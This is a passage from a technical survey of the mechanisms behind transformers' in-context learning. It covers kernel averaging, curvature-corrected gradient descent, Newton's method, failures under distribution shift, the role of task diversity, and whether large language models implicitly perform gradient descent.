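The experiments support the formula. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a single head on prompts with 100 demonstrations on the unit sphere in five dimensions, each labelled by the nearest of five random directions. On 512 prompts, the head's loss, confidence and probability for the correct class almost equalled those of the kernel formula with the best values for its two constants. In some training runs the head instead attended to the demonstrations farthest from the query and voted against their labels, as a negative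 head would on its own.

Linear attention did worse on this task. In two dimensions it had trouble with classes in small regions, because many moderately close demonstrations of another class could outweigh the few nearest ones. To find out which features of softmax helped, Dragutinović and colleagues removed them one at a time. A kernel step with a well-chosen width but a fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax head, though its loss was higher because it was less confident. A softmax head with its kernel width fixed at a poor value gained little from its adaptive learning rate. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from learning how local the average should be, while dividing by the total weight mainly improves the confidence of the predictions.

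## Which algorithm do deeper transformers run on these averages?

A transformer with several layers could take one plain gradient step per layer, but trained ones do better than that. A layer can change the inputs as well as the labels, and attention can compute an average that shows how to change them. This average is the sample covariance of the inputs (for inputs centred on zero),

$$S = \frac{1}{N} X^\top X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top.$$

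With $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$ as before, the gradient of half the mean squared error is $Sw - m$. The matrix $S$ therefore contains the curvatures of the risk, and the least squares solution is $S^{-1}m$. A linear attention head that uses the inputs as query vectors, keys and values gives token $j$

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_j \cdot x_i)\, x_i = S x_j.$$

No token has to store the whole matrix, because each one receives the product of $S$ with its own input.

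### Curvature correction

Von Oswald and colleagues add this average to their gradient step. The same head that updates the labels also changes every input, including the query's, to

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_j$$

for some number $\gamma$. They call the combined method GD++. The label slots hold residuals, which are still a linear function of the new inputs if $I - \gamma S$ is invertible. The next layer therefore has an ordinary regression problem to solve, but a direction that had curvature $\lambda$ now has curvature $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$.

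With $\gamma = 0.07$, curvatures of 10 and 1 become 0.90 and 0.86. One gradient step of size 1.13 then removes about 98% of the error in both directions, while even the best single step size removes only 18% on the original inputs. A real prompt usually has other curvatures in between, which are harder to even out in one layer. A curvature of 5, for example, becomes 2.1.

Trained linear transformers appear to use GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies one layer twice, and it had a lower loss than two steps of plain gradient descent. GD++ with a tuned step size and $\gamma$ matched the model's loss and predictions. GD++ also matched a five-layer model almost perfectly once each layer had its own step size and $\gamma$. But averaging the five-layer model's weights with the hand-built ones raised the loss, so the weights are weaker evidence that the deeper model uses GD++.

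Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in three-layer linear transformers with five-dimensional inputs of covariance $\Lambda$. When the layers could change only the labels, they learned gradient steps preconditioned by $\Lambda^{-1}$. When they could also change the inputs, they learned the GD++ transformation as well, and their step sizes grew from layer to layer as the problem became better conditioned. The accompanying theorems show that weights of this form can make the gradient of the training loss arbitrarily small. They don't show that such weights are global minima or, as *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out, that training reaches them.

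### Newton's method in one dimension

Another way to use curvature is to compute $S^{-1}$ itself. The iterative form of Newton's method improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k m.$$

Substituting the update into $I - SM_{k+1}$ gives

$$I - S M_{k+1} = (I - S M_k)^2,$$

so each step squares the relative error, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by the fixed matrix $I - \eta S$.

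The running example has $S = 14/3$, $m = 9$ and a least squares slope of 1.929. In the table, both methods start from a slope of 0.9, the result of one gradient step of size 0.1 from zero. For Newton's method this means $M_0 = 0.1$. The first Newton step gives $M_1 = 0.2 - 0.01 \times 14/3 = 0.1533$, and the second gives $M_2 = 0.1969$.

| Further steps | Newton slope | Newton error | Gradient descent slope | Gradient descent error |
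|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.029 | 0.900 | 1.029 |
| 1 | 1.380 | 0.549 | 1.380 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 1.773 | 0.156 | 1.636 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 1.916 | 0.013 | 1.773 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 1.928 | 0.0001 | 1.845 | 0.083 |

If Newton's method starts from $M_0 = \eta I$, $k$ steps give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from zero, in any number of dimensions. With a condition number of 100 and a step size of one over the largest curvature, gradient descent takes 459 steps to reduce the error in the direction of least curvature to 1% of its initial value, while Newton's method takes nine.

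### How many layers Newton's method needs

A Newton step is also an average over the demonstrations. Suppose that each token $t$ holds both $x_t$ and $M x_t$. A head with $x_t$ as the query vector, and $M x_j$ as both key and value, outputs

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (M x_j \cdot x_t)\, M x_j = M S M x_t,$$

which is the term that the update subtracts. Fu, Chen and colleagues use this construction in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Their transformer takes $k$ Newton steps with $k + 8$ layers, of which three prepare the starting matrix and five compute the prediction.

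*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear attention and reduces the overhead to three layers. One Newton step takes two layers for a general matrix but only one for a symmetric matrix such as $S$. The ridge regression construction described earlier needed 125 gradient steps, and so 126 layers, for an error of 0.01 at a condition number of 10. Seven Newton steps from the same starting point are as accurate as 128 gradient steps, so about ten layers would be enough. Newton's method needs more working space, because each token has to store intermediate results that gradient descent does not need.

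Logistic regression is harder because the curvature changes with the weights, so the transformer has to invert a new matrix at every step. Giannou and colleagues use $11 + 2k$ layers for each Newton step, where $k$ is the number of iterations needed for the inversion. With a ridge penalty of 0.1 and an error of 0.01 per step, their bound is about 27 layers per step (with base-2 logarithms). The number of steps grows only as $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the width grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where $\varepsilon$ is the final error.

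### Matching layers to steps

To find out which method trained models resemble, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer in the same way as Garg and colleagues. They then froze the model and trained a new output layer on each layer's activations to get a set of predictions from each layer. They ran Newton's method and gradient descent, and for each transformer layer they found the number of steps of each method whose errors across the prompt had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors. They also compared the weight vectors implied by the predictions and found the same trends.

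From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton steps. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of them. This is expected if the layers converge about as fast as Newton's method, since every Newton step doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps. The last few layers were close to least squares and changed little.

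A second test used inputs with ten directions of variance 100 and ten of variance 1, rotated at random for every prompt. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton steps, the same number as for inputs of equal variance, whereas gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. The random rotation rules out a fixed preconditioner, such as $\Lambda^{-1}$, stored in the weights, so the model must have obtained the curvature from the prompt.

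This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method itself, because BFGS showed the same linear trend. BFGS is also a second-order method (one that uses curvature), but it estimates the curvature from successive gradients. The literal construction doesn't fit the results, because it needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ Newton steps, so a 12-layer transformer could take only four steps, not 21.

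Giannou and colleagues compared linear transformers of one to six layers with Newton's method and a faster third-order variant. The transformers' predictions fell between those of the two methods, perhaps because the highest matrix power they can compute does too. Each linear attention layer multiplies three quantities taken from its input, so two layers starting from a symmetric matrix can produce its powers up to the ninth. Two Newton steps reach the seventh power, and two third-order steps reach the seventeenth. The trained models may simply be combining the available powers well, without following either method.

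### Two descriptions of the same update

Curvature correction can also account for the fast convergence. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove that GD++, with suitable settings, needs a number of steps proportional to

$$\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. Newton's method has the same rate. The speed comes from repeatedly transforming the inputs. If $\gamma$ is always a third of the inverse of the largest current curvature, a condition number of 100 falls to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003 over eight layers. A gradient step on the transformed inputs then removes nearly all the remaining error. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this result and count it as support for their own conclusion, since such a model does use second-order information.

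In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. One head per layer was enough, and the products of its weight matrices were almost diagonal, so three numbers described each layer. The resulting update had the form of GD++ and reproduced the activations layer by layer, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

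Lutz and colleagues nevertheless object to calling the update gradient descent. The model never receives a weight vector to optimise, and they see the update as a way of conditioning the inputs, similar to Newton's method, combined with direct prediction. Both sides accept the form of the update but disagree about how to interpret it. Lutz and colleagues' proof of fast convergence also scales the input update by a third of the inverse of the largest curvature, while the trained models learned a factor of about 1 times that inverse. The weights are therefore good evidence for the form of the update, but the theorem does not directly establish how fast the trained models converge.

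### A layer that can use the empirical risk

None of these methods needs to know how well the current predictor fits. Vladymyrov and colleagues studied a task where this information is useful, linear regression with a noise level that varies between prompts. GD++ did poorly because it behaved as if every prompt had the same noise. Trained linear transformers did better by using further terms, including one that multiplies each label slot by a factor of the form

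$$1 + \omega \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the current content of demonstration $i$'s label slot and $\omega$ is a learned number.

In the first layer, the sum measures the size of the labels. If later layers store residuals in these slots, the same sum is $N$ times the empirical risk of the current fit. This term could therefore distinguish the two sets of labels that gradient descent treated alike in the earlier example. With a negative $\omega$, a larger risk shrinks the prediction more, roughly as ridge regression does when the labels are noisier. A trained linear transformer could thus use an estimated risk without comparing a list of candidate predictors.

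### Approximating the answer without a textbook algorithm

The training loss depends on how accurate the predictions are, not on how the model computes them. Mahankali and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers with enough capacity learn ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal predictor for their noisy tasks. A deep model could approximate this predictor directly, with each layer making whatever correction most reduces the final error. The layer-by-layer comparison can't rule this out, because training a new output layer finds the best linear readout of a layer's activations, and the model itself may not use that estimate.

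Even in one dimension, a transformer could compute the least squares slope, $m/S$, in several ways. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) observes that gradient descent performs this division implicitly, by repeated multiplication and addition. A related paper, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), constructs a transformer that approximates the division with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each token's vector. Trained models only partly matched this construction, and the model from one training run may have performed the division differently.

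Tests outside the training range give stronger evidence against an exact algorithm. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noise-free problems with 20 demonstrations in five dimensions. At first, the transformers' error fell faster with depth than gradient descent's error falls with steps, as Fu and colleagues had found. But it levelled off at about $10^{-8}$, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, whereas gradient descent's error kept falling to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, about a million times lower.

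They also made the true weights, and therefore the labels, ten times larger. With a fixed number of steps, gradient descent and Newton's method both give predictions proportional to the labels, so their squared error would grow at most a hundredfold, apart from rounding. The error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$. Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which a single softmax layer cannot do exactly. These results are still consistent with the transformer running an approximate version of either algorithm that works only in the training range.

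*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) searches for prompts that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer. In its experiments, transformers and least squares often made very different predictions on prompts designed to mislead transformers, although they agree on ordinary prompts.

### Interventions that could separate the algorithms

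Altering a model's activations can distinguish between algorithms that give the same output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting language models, describes a test called an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the model were using the proposed algorithm.

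For example, suppose two prompts both have the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the query 4, but the labels are 2, 5 and 5 in prompt A and 4, 10 and 10 in prompt B. After the first layer, we copy the demonstrations' label slots from B into A, then run the remaining layers until they converge.

- In the Newton construction, the label slots still hold the original labels, so the prediction should become B's, 15.43.
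- With label updates, as in GD++, they hold only B's remaining residuals, while the query's slot keeps the progress already made on A. After a first step of size 0.2, the prediction should be 8.23.

This test would not distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent that stores its weights separately, which also leaves the labels unchanged and would also give 15.43. Telling them apart requires another intervention, exchanging the contents of the working space between A and B. In the Newton construction, the stored vectors $M x_j$ depend only on the inputs, so exchanging them should change nothing at any layer. Gradient descent's stored weights depend on the labels, so exchanging them just before the final prediction should change the answer.

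Intervention tests can fail even when a quantity is clearly present in the activations. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) examined 25 transformers trained on simple linear regression. The slope $w$ could be decoded from their activations, and the paper tested whether changing the encoded slope changed the predictions to match. The intervention worked in four models, partly worked in five, and failed in the other 16. Those 16 models either did not use the encoded slope or used it in a form that the intervention missed.

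## When do the estimates go wrong?

Some bad predictions come from a bad average, which a head produces when a few demonstrations hold nearly all the attention weight or, in very long prompts, when small attention weights round to zero. A head can also average accurately and still contribute to a wrong prediction if the parameters that process its output suit different data. Several of the best-understood failures are of this second kind, and a single layer of linear attention shows how they arise.

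### Inputs with a different spread

Suppose the layer was trained on long prompts whose inputs had variance 1. Its preconditioner, the number by which it multiplies the mean $m$ of label times input, is then 1. In a new prompt the inputs have variance 4, so $m$ approaches $4w$ as the prompt grows. Least squares would divide $m$ by 4, but the layer still multiplies it by 1, so its slope approaches four times the true slope $w$. Its squared error then approaches nine times that of always predicting 0, and adding demonstrations only brings the slope closer to $4w$.

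A change of units is enough to cause this. In the running example, with demonstrations $(1, 2)$, $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 5)$, a preconditioner of $3/14$ gives exactly the least squares slope, 1.93. If the same inputs are recorded in units half as large, they become 2, 4 and 6. The correct slope falls to 0.96, but $m$ doubles, so the layer's slope rises to 3.86. For a query of 8 (4 in the old units), the layer predicts 30.9 instead of 7.7.

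Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to work out which changes a trained layer tolerates. If the training inputs had covariance $\Lambda$ and the demonstrations in a new prompt have covariance $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$, the prediction for long prompts is approximately

$$x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Lambda^{-1} \Lambda_{\text{new}}\, w.$$

Task shift, a change in how the labels depend on the inputs, does little harm. The formula holds for any $w$, however large, and if the labels are noisy or nonlinear, the layer still approaches the best linear predictor. Query shift, where only the query comes from a new distribution, is also harmless when the prompt is long, because $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ still equals $\Lambda$. In a short prompt, the query may be orthogonal to every demonstration's input, and if $\Lambda = I$ the layer then predicts 0. Covariate shift, a change in the distribution of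 the demonstrations' inputs, makes $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ differ from $\Lambda$. For example, multiplying every input by $c$ multiplies the ratio of the prediction to the correct answer by $c^2$.

The same factor appears in Tan and Zhao (2026). *Ordinary Least Squares Is a Special Case of Transformer* sets the weights of a linear attention layer so that one pass reproduces least squares exactly. These weights already contain the inverse covariance of the training inputs, so the layer avoids the hardest part of the calculation. On a prompt with a different covariance, its slopes are off by the factor $\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda_{\text{new}}$, which can mix the slopes as well as rescale them. If two inputs were uncorrelated in training but have a correlation of 0.5 in the prompt, a true weight vector of $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0.5)$, and the second input appears to have an effect only because it is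 correlated with the first.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that training on prompts with many different covariances does not fix this problem for a single layer. In their example, each input's variance is drawn afresh from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long prompts, the best single preconditioner is $1/3$. The layer then estimates the slope for an input with variance $\lambda$ as $\lambda/3$ times its true value, which is right only at $\lambda = 3$ and averages one third of the true slope. This compromise favours large variances because those inputs contribute most to the squared error. The layer's squared error is still only a third of that from always answering 0, while least squares has no error.

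The experiments with randomly rotated inputs in the previous section indicated that a deeper transformer can obtain the covariance from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the limits of this ability in GPT-2-style models with 20-dimensional inputs. Models trained only on inputs of variance 1 coped with the exponential variances but failed when these were four or nine times larger. Training on varied covariances improved the results at high variance, but the models still did worse than least squares at nine times the training scale. Their errors also jumped on prompts longer than those in training, perhaps because the position vectors for the extra positions were untrained.

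### Larger labels

Deep softmax transformers don't scale their predictions in proportion to the labels, as the test with tenfold labels in the previous section showed. In the formula for a single linear layer, doubling every label doubles $m$ and therefore the prediction, so larger weight vectors should cause that layer no trouble. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer models on noise-free polynomials of degree 1 to 6, one degree per model. The inputs and coefficients were uniform between −1 and 1, and each prompt held up to 41 points. They then drew the coefficients from a wider range, $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$, and kept the input range unchanged. The prompt still determines the polynomial, so least squares remains exact.

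The table gives the mean squared error for straight lines. Its last row is the expected error of always answering 0, which is $4\sigma^2/9$.

| Method | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 5$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
| Trained on the range −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
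| Set network | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Transformer features with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Kernel-weighted average of the labels | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Always 0 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

At $\sigma = 10$, the errors of the kernel average and the built-in ridge regression are roughly a hundred times larger, as expected when predictions scale with the labels. The standard transformer's error grows by a factor of about three million. The transformer is still more accurate than always predicting 0, but the kernel average, which was far less accurate than the transformer at the training scale, is now ten times more accurate.

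Naim and colleagues found the same weakness in a harder setting, where random neural networks with ten inputs generated the labels. They scored the transformer by its squared error divided by the mean squared label, so always answering 0 scores 1. The transformer scored 0.23 under training conditions and 0.79 with labels ten times larger. Widening the input range from 1 to 3 alone raised the score to 0.77. These networks have no bias terms, so tripling the inputs exactly triples the labels, and a learner that first rescaled each prompt would have stayed at 0.23.

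### Is the average or the rest of the network to blame?

Naim and colleagues propose two causes, both in the architecture. One is the normalisation step that most transformers apply just before the output. It rescales the final vector to a limited length, so the prediction can never exceed a fixed bound, whatever the prompt contains. They prove this, and in their experiments the predictions level off at fixed values when the query moves far outside the training range. But removing the step and retraining did not help, as the table shows, because something else causes errors well before the bound matters.

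The other proposed cause is a faulty average, in which widely spread scores shrink the effective sample size. In the straight-line model, the effective sample size in the first layer fell to about 1.8 tokens when the query's range was nine times the training range.

The evidence that this causes the errors in the table is weak. Naim and colleagues took that measurement while changing the query, but the table shows errors from changing the coefficients. Making the attention weights more even also didn't reduce the error at $\sigma = 10$, which was 30.0 when they halved the scores of a trained model and 30.4 when they trained a model with flatter attention from the start.

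The researchers' set network is the best evidence against blaming attention. Like the uniform-attention model described earlier, it takes a plain mean of features between two small networks. It has no attention weights to concentrate and no final normalisation, but its errors grow even faster than the transformer's. The averaging step cannot be at fault here, because the networks before and after it learned from labels in a narrow range and give poor results outside that range.

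The training range probably explains much of the transformer's failure as well. Widening it to between −5 and 5 cut the error at $\sigma = 5$ from 4.29 to 0.03. A model trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also did badly on inputs from −1 to 0, so inputs don't have to be larger than those in training for a model to fail. Widening the range doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Training on the range −100 to 100 left errors above 2,000 even at small scales, though Naim and colleagues do not count this against the architecture, because the targets there vary enormously.

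The built-in ridge regression avoids the problem because a transformer computes features from the inputs alone and an exact formula fits the labels. Multiplying the labels by ten therefore multiplies the prediction by ten. This protects only against the shift the formula covers, and someone has to know in advance that ridge regression suits the task.

In an earlier comparison, *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) also found that transformers cope better than set networks when the shift is small. They trained both on linear regression with ten standard Gaussian inputs, then moved the mean of every input from 0 to 2 or 4. At a mean of 2, the transformers' errors grew more gradually while the set networks became erratic, and at 4 both failed. Accuracy under training conditions did not predict which model would handle the shift better.

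The shift to means of 2 would be drastic for a fixed preconditioner, although it is called mild. The mean of $x x^\top$ goes from $I$ to $I + \mu\mu^\top$, where $\mu$ is the vector of new means. Along $\mu$ it grows by a factor of 41, so a single linear layer would overestimate that part of the slope by the same factor. When the means are 4, the factor is 161. The transformers' more gradual decline suggests that they adjust to the prompt's inputs to some extent. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz leave open why transformers do this better than networks designed to ignore the order of the demonstrations.

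### Too few training tasks

A model can also fail on prompts with familiar inputs and familiar labels, if it saw too few tasks in training. Suppose that training used only $M$ weight vectors, $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, again and again. The predictor with the lowest training loss is then

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{N}{2\sigma^2}\, \hat{L}_N(w^{(i)})\Big),$$

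where $\hat{L}_N$ is the mean squared error over the $N$ demonstrations and $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance. These are the same Bayesian weights as in the choice between lags, now applied to stored tasks. The risk estimates behind them are sound, but the list of candidates is too short.

Suppose the memorising predictor has stored slopes of 1 and 3, but the true slope is 2.2, with inputs of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25. After 16 demonstrations, its odds in favour of 3 are typically about a hundred billion to one, and more demonstrations raise those odds further even though 3 is wrong. Its squared error settles at 0.64, while a regression on the same demonstrations would have an error of roughly 0.02.

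In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained 8-layer transformers on eight-dimensional regression problems with up to 16 demonstrations, varying only the number of tasks (distinct weight vectors). With up to about 64 tasks, the models matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew beyond that, they approached ridge regression, which suits any task drawn from the underlying Gaussian, much faster than the memorising predictor did.

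Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000) by testing the effect of extra training data. Below the threshold, training on more prompts from the same tasks made the model more like the memorising predictor, while above it the extra prompts made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have lowered the training loss. The threshold is therefore where the effect of extra training changes, not where errors on new tasks become large. This is compatible with Garg and colleagues' result that their model did nearly as well with 10,000 training vectors as with 32 million.

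The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from $2^{14}$ at eight dimensions to $2^{16}$ at 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the models less accurate. Making small models deeper or wider raised it, presumably because they could then store more.

### A phase transition in linear attention

For linear attention the transition can be calculated. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, let the dimension $d$, the prompt length and the number of training tasks $k$ grow in proportion, with the number of training prompts growing as $d^2$. They compare the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks. In the limit of long prompts and plentiful data, and without label noise, the gap between the two is

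$$1 - \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } k > d,$$

on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1.

The formula has a geometric explanation. On a long prompt, the mean $m$ is accurate for any task. But the $k$ training vectors span only $k$ of the $d$ directions, and the preconditioner learns to pass only the signal in those directions. For a new task, the layer therefore discards an average share $1 - k/d$ of the task vector's squared length, which is half when there are half as many training tasks as dimensions. The error again comes from the stored weights, not from the average. Parts of the derivation rest on heuristic arguments, which Lu and colleagues support with simulations.

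For eight-dimensional inputs, the formula puts the threshold at eight tasks, about two thousand times fewer than Raventós and colleagues found. The two results are about different kinds of memorisation. A linear layer cannot store a list of tasks and can only favour the directions in which they lie, whereas a deep transformer can store thousands of separate vectors if it trains for long enough. Lu and colleagues found a similar transition near $k = d$ in a small softmax transformer, but they used only $10d^2$ training prompts, or 4,000 for 20 dimensions, while Raventós and colleagues used 128 million.

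### When memorising wins

The length of training matters as much as the number of tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on regression, classification and estimating the contents of urns. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. A model can therefore lose its ability to handle new tasks while its training loss is still improving.

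They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better but is more complex, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The simpler predictor has the advantage early in training, but as data accumulate, the difference in loss counts for more and eventually outweighs the difference in complexity. They modelled the output as a weighted mix of the two predictors, using a formula with three fitted parameters, and reproduced the outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula also predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time until memorisation takes over. A model that seems safely past the threshold may therefore just be memorising very slowly, although Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold after training small models four times as long.

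The formula describes behaviour, not circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the circuits in two-layer transformers trained on $K$ different Markov chains and found two thresholds in $K$. Below the lower one, a memorising circuit forms first and the model never learns to handle new chains well. Above it, a generalising circuit forms first. Between the thresholds, generalisation is temporary, and halving the distance to the upper threshold makes it last about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, the network keeps generalising, apparently because it cannot store and retrieve so many chains.

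Both circuits average over the prompt. In the generalising circuit, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current token and averages what followed them. In the memorising circuit, that layer averages broadly over the whole sequence, and the feed-forward layer uses the result to look up one of the stored chains. A model with broad, even attention weights may therefore be recalling a stored chain rather than estimating a new task. Gibson and colleagues identified these circuits by cutting connections one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed.

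### Tasks that change midway

The failures described so far involve prompts with a single task. If the first ten demonstrations follow a slope of 1 and the next ten a slope of 3, with equally spread inputs, the plain mean and least squares on the whole prompt both give a slope of about 2, which is wrong for either task. After 20 more demonstrations of the new task, the estimated slope is still only 2.5. A head could use position to give recent tokens more weight, but training on single-task prompts discourages this, because ignoring early demonstrations only raises the error on such prompts.

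*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) tested switches between tasks within a prompt, using small transformers and two-dimensional inputs. In linear tasks, the labels were $w \cdot x$. In quadratic tasks, the weights were applied to the squares of the inputs. No training prompt mixed the two. Test prompts began with up to 20 demonstrations of one type, continued with up to 20 of the other, and ended with a query of the later type. More linear demonstrations at the start reliably made the quadratic predictions worse. Additional quadratic demonstrations reduced the error, but by less and less.

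Plain averaging would produce this pattern. Linear labels are uncorrelated with the squares of Gaussian inputs, so when label times squared input is averaged over the prompt, the early demonstrations add nothing to the sum on average but still increase the count it is divided by. With 20 linear and 5 quadratic demonstrations, the estimated weights shrink to a fifth of their proper size, which leaves 64% of the squared error of always answering 0. This falls to 44% with 10 quadratic demonstrations and 25% with 20. But any method that treats the whole prompt as evidence about one task would also recover gradually, so the pattern doesn't show that the model is averaging.

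The order of training also mattered. Models recovered fastest when they had trained first on one type of task and then only on the type they had to switch to. Models trained on a random mixture throughout were the least robust. This surprised Rød and colleagues, but a model that spent the second half of its training only on quadratic tasks may have partly lost the ability to fit linear ones, so the early linear demonstrations would mislead it less.

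## Do large language models average over their demonstrations?

Attention heads in large language models do not necessarily work like those in the small transformers above. To tell whether they average, researchers need predictions that differ between averaging and lookup.

### What an averaging head predicts

If a head attends evenly to the labels of $N$ demonstrations, its output stays the same when the demonstrations are reordered. Replacing one label changes the output by $1/N$ of the difference between the old and new value vectors, or one eighth for eight demonstrations. A head that retrieves puts most of its weight on the few demonstrations that match the query. If a single match has 90% of the weight, replacing its label changes the output by 0.9 of the difference, while replacing any of the other seven labels changes it by about 0.014 of the difference.

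Many heads will fall between these extremes. For example, if six of twelve demonstrations match, a head that attends evenly to those six retrieves a class and averages within it.

The predictions also concern the head's output, which can behave differently from the model's answer. A small shift in an average can flip a close decision. The order of the demonstrations can matter too, because under a causal mask each demonstration's vectors depend on the demonstrations before it. With this mask, two layers of the label-update construction predict 9.19 for the running example in its original order and 9.74 in reverse. So a model's heads may still be averaging even if its answers depend on order.

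### The claim of implicit gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) make the best-known claim that language models do something like this. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, they argue that in-context learning is implicit finetuning, meaning that the demonstrations affect the model as a few steps of further training would.

Their argument starts from the link between gradient descent and linear attention described earlier. Training a linear layer on inputs $x_i$ adds the matrix $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$ to its weights, where the error signal $e_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the step size. On a new input, this matrix has the same effect as linear attention with keys $x_i$ and values $e_i$. Dai and colleagues apply the identity in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the tokens of the demonstrations from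 those of the query text:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{query text}} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) + \sum_{i \in \text{demos}} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\, q.$$

Here $W_{\text{ZSL}} = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top$ describes the head without demonstrations (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning), and $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ looks like an update to it.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any weights, including random ones. The update is a gradient step only if the value vectors are the error signals of some loss. The value vectors in von Oswald and colleagues' construction meet this condition because they contain residuals. Dai and colleagues call the value vectors "meta-gradients" by analogy, without identifying a loss that would produce them.

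With softmax, the demonstrations also replace part of the head's zero-shot output instead of adding to it. If they receive a share $a$ of the attention, the head outputs $(1-a)$ times its zero-shot output plus $a$ times an average over the demonstrations.

For evidence, Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with actual finetuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They finetuned only the key and value matrices, using each demonstration once. Of the answers that finetuning corrected, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Much of this overlap could arise even if the two methods worked differently. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, demonstrations raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, so in-context learning must have corrected at least three quarters of the model's zero-shot errors on that dataset.

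They also found that both methods changed the attention outputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with roughly 0 for random changes. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the measure inflates this figure. It rescales the vectors before subtracting them, so even two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 if they are large enough. Without the rescaling, the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.086 over five datasets, and an untrained model scored 0.088. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so this similarity is not evidence that a trained one has learned to run gradient descent. The trained model did score higher on average on a second measure, based on changes in attention weights.

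### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute the claim more broadly. They mainly object that transformers built by hand, or trained on the same tasks used to test them, are not evidence about models trained to predict text.

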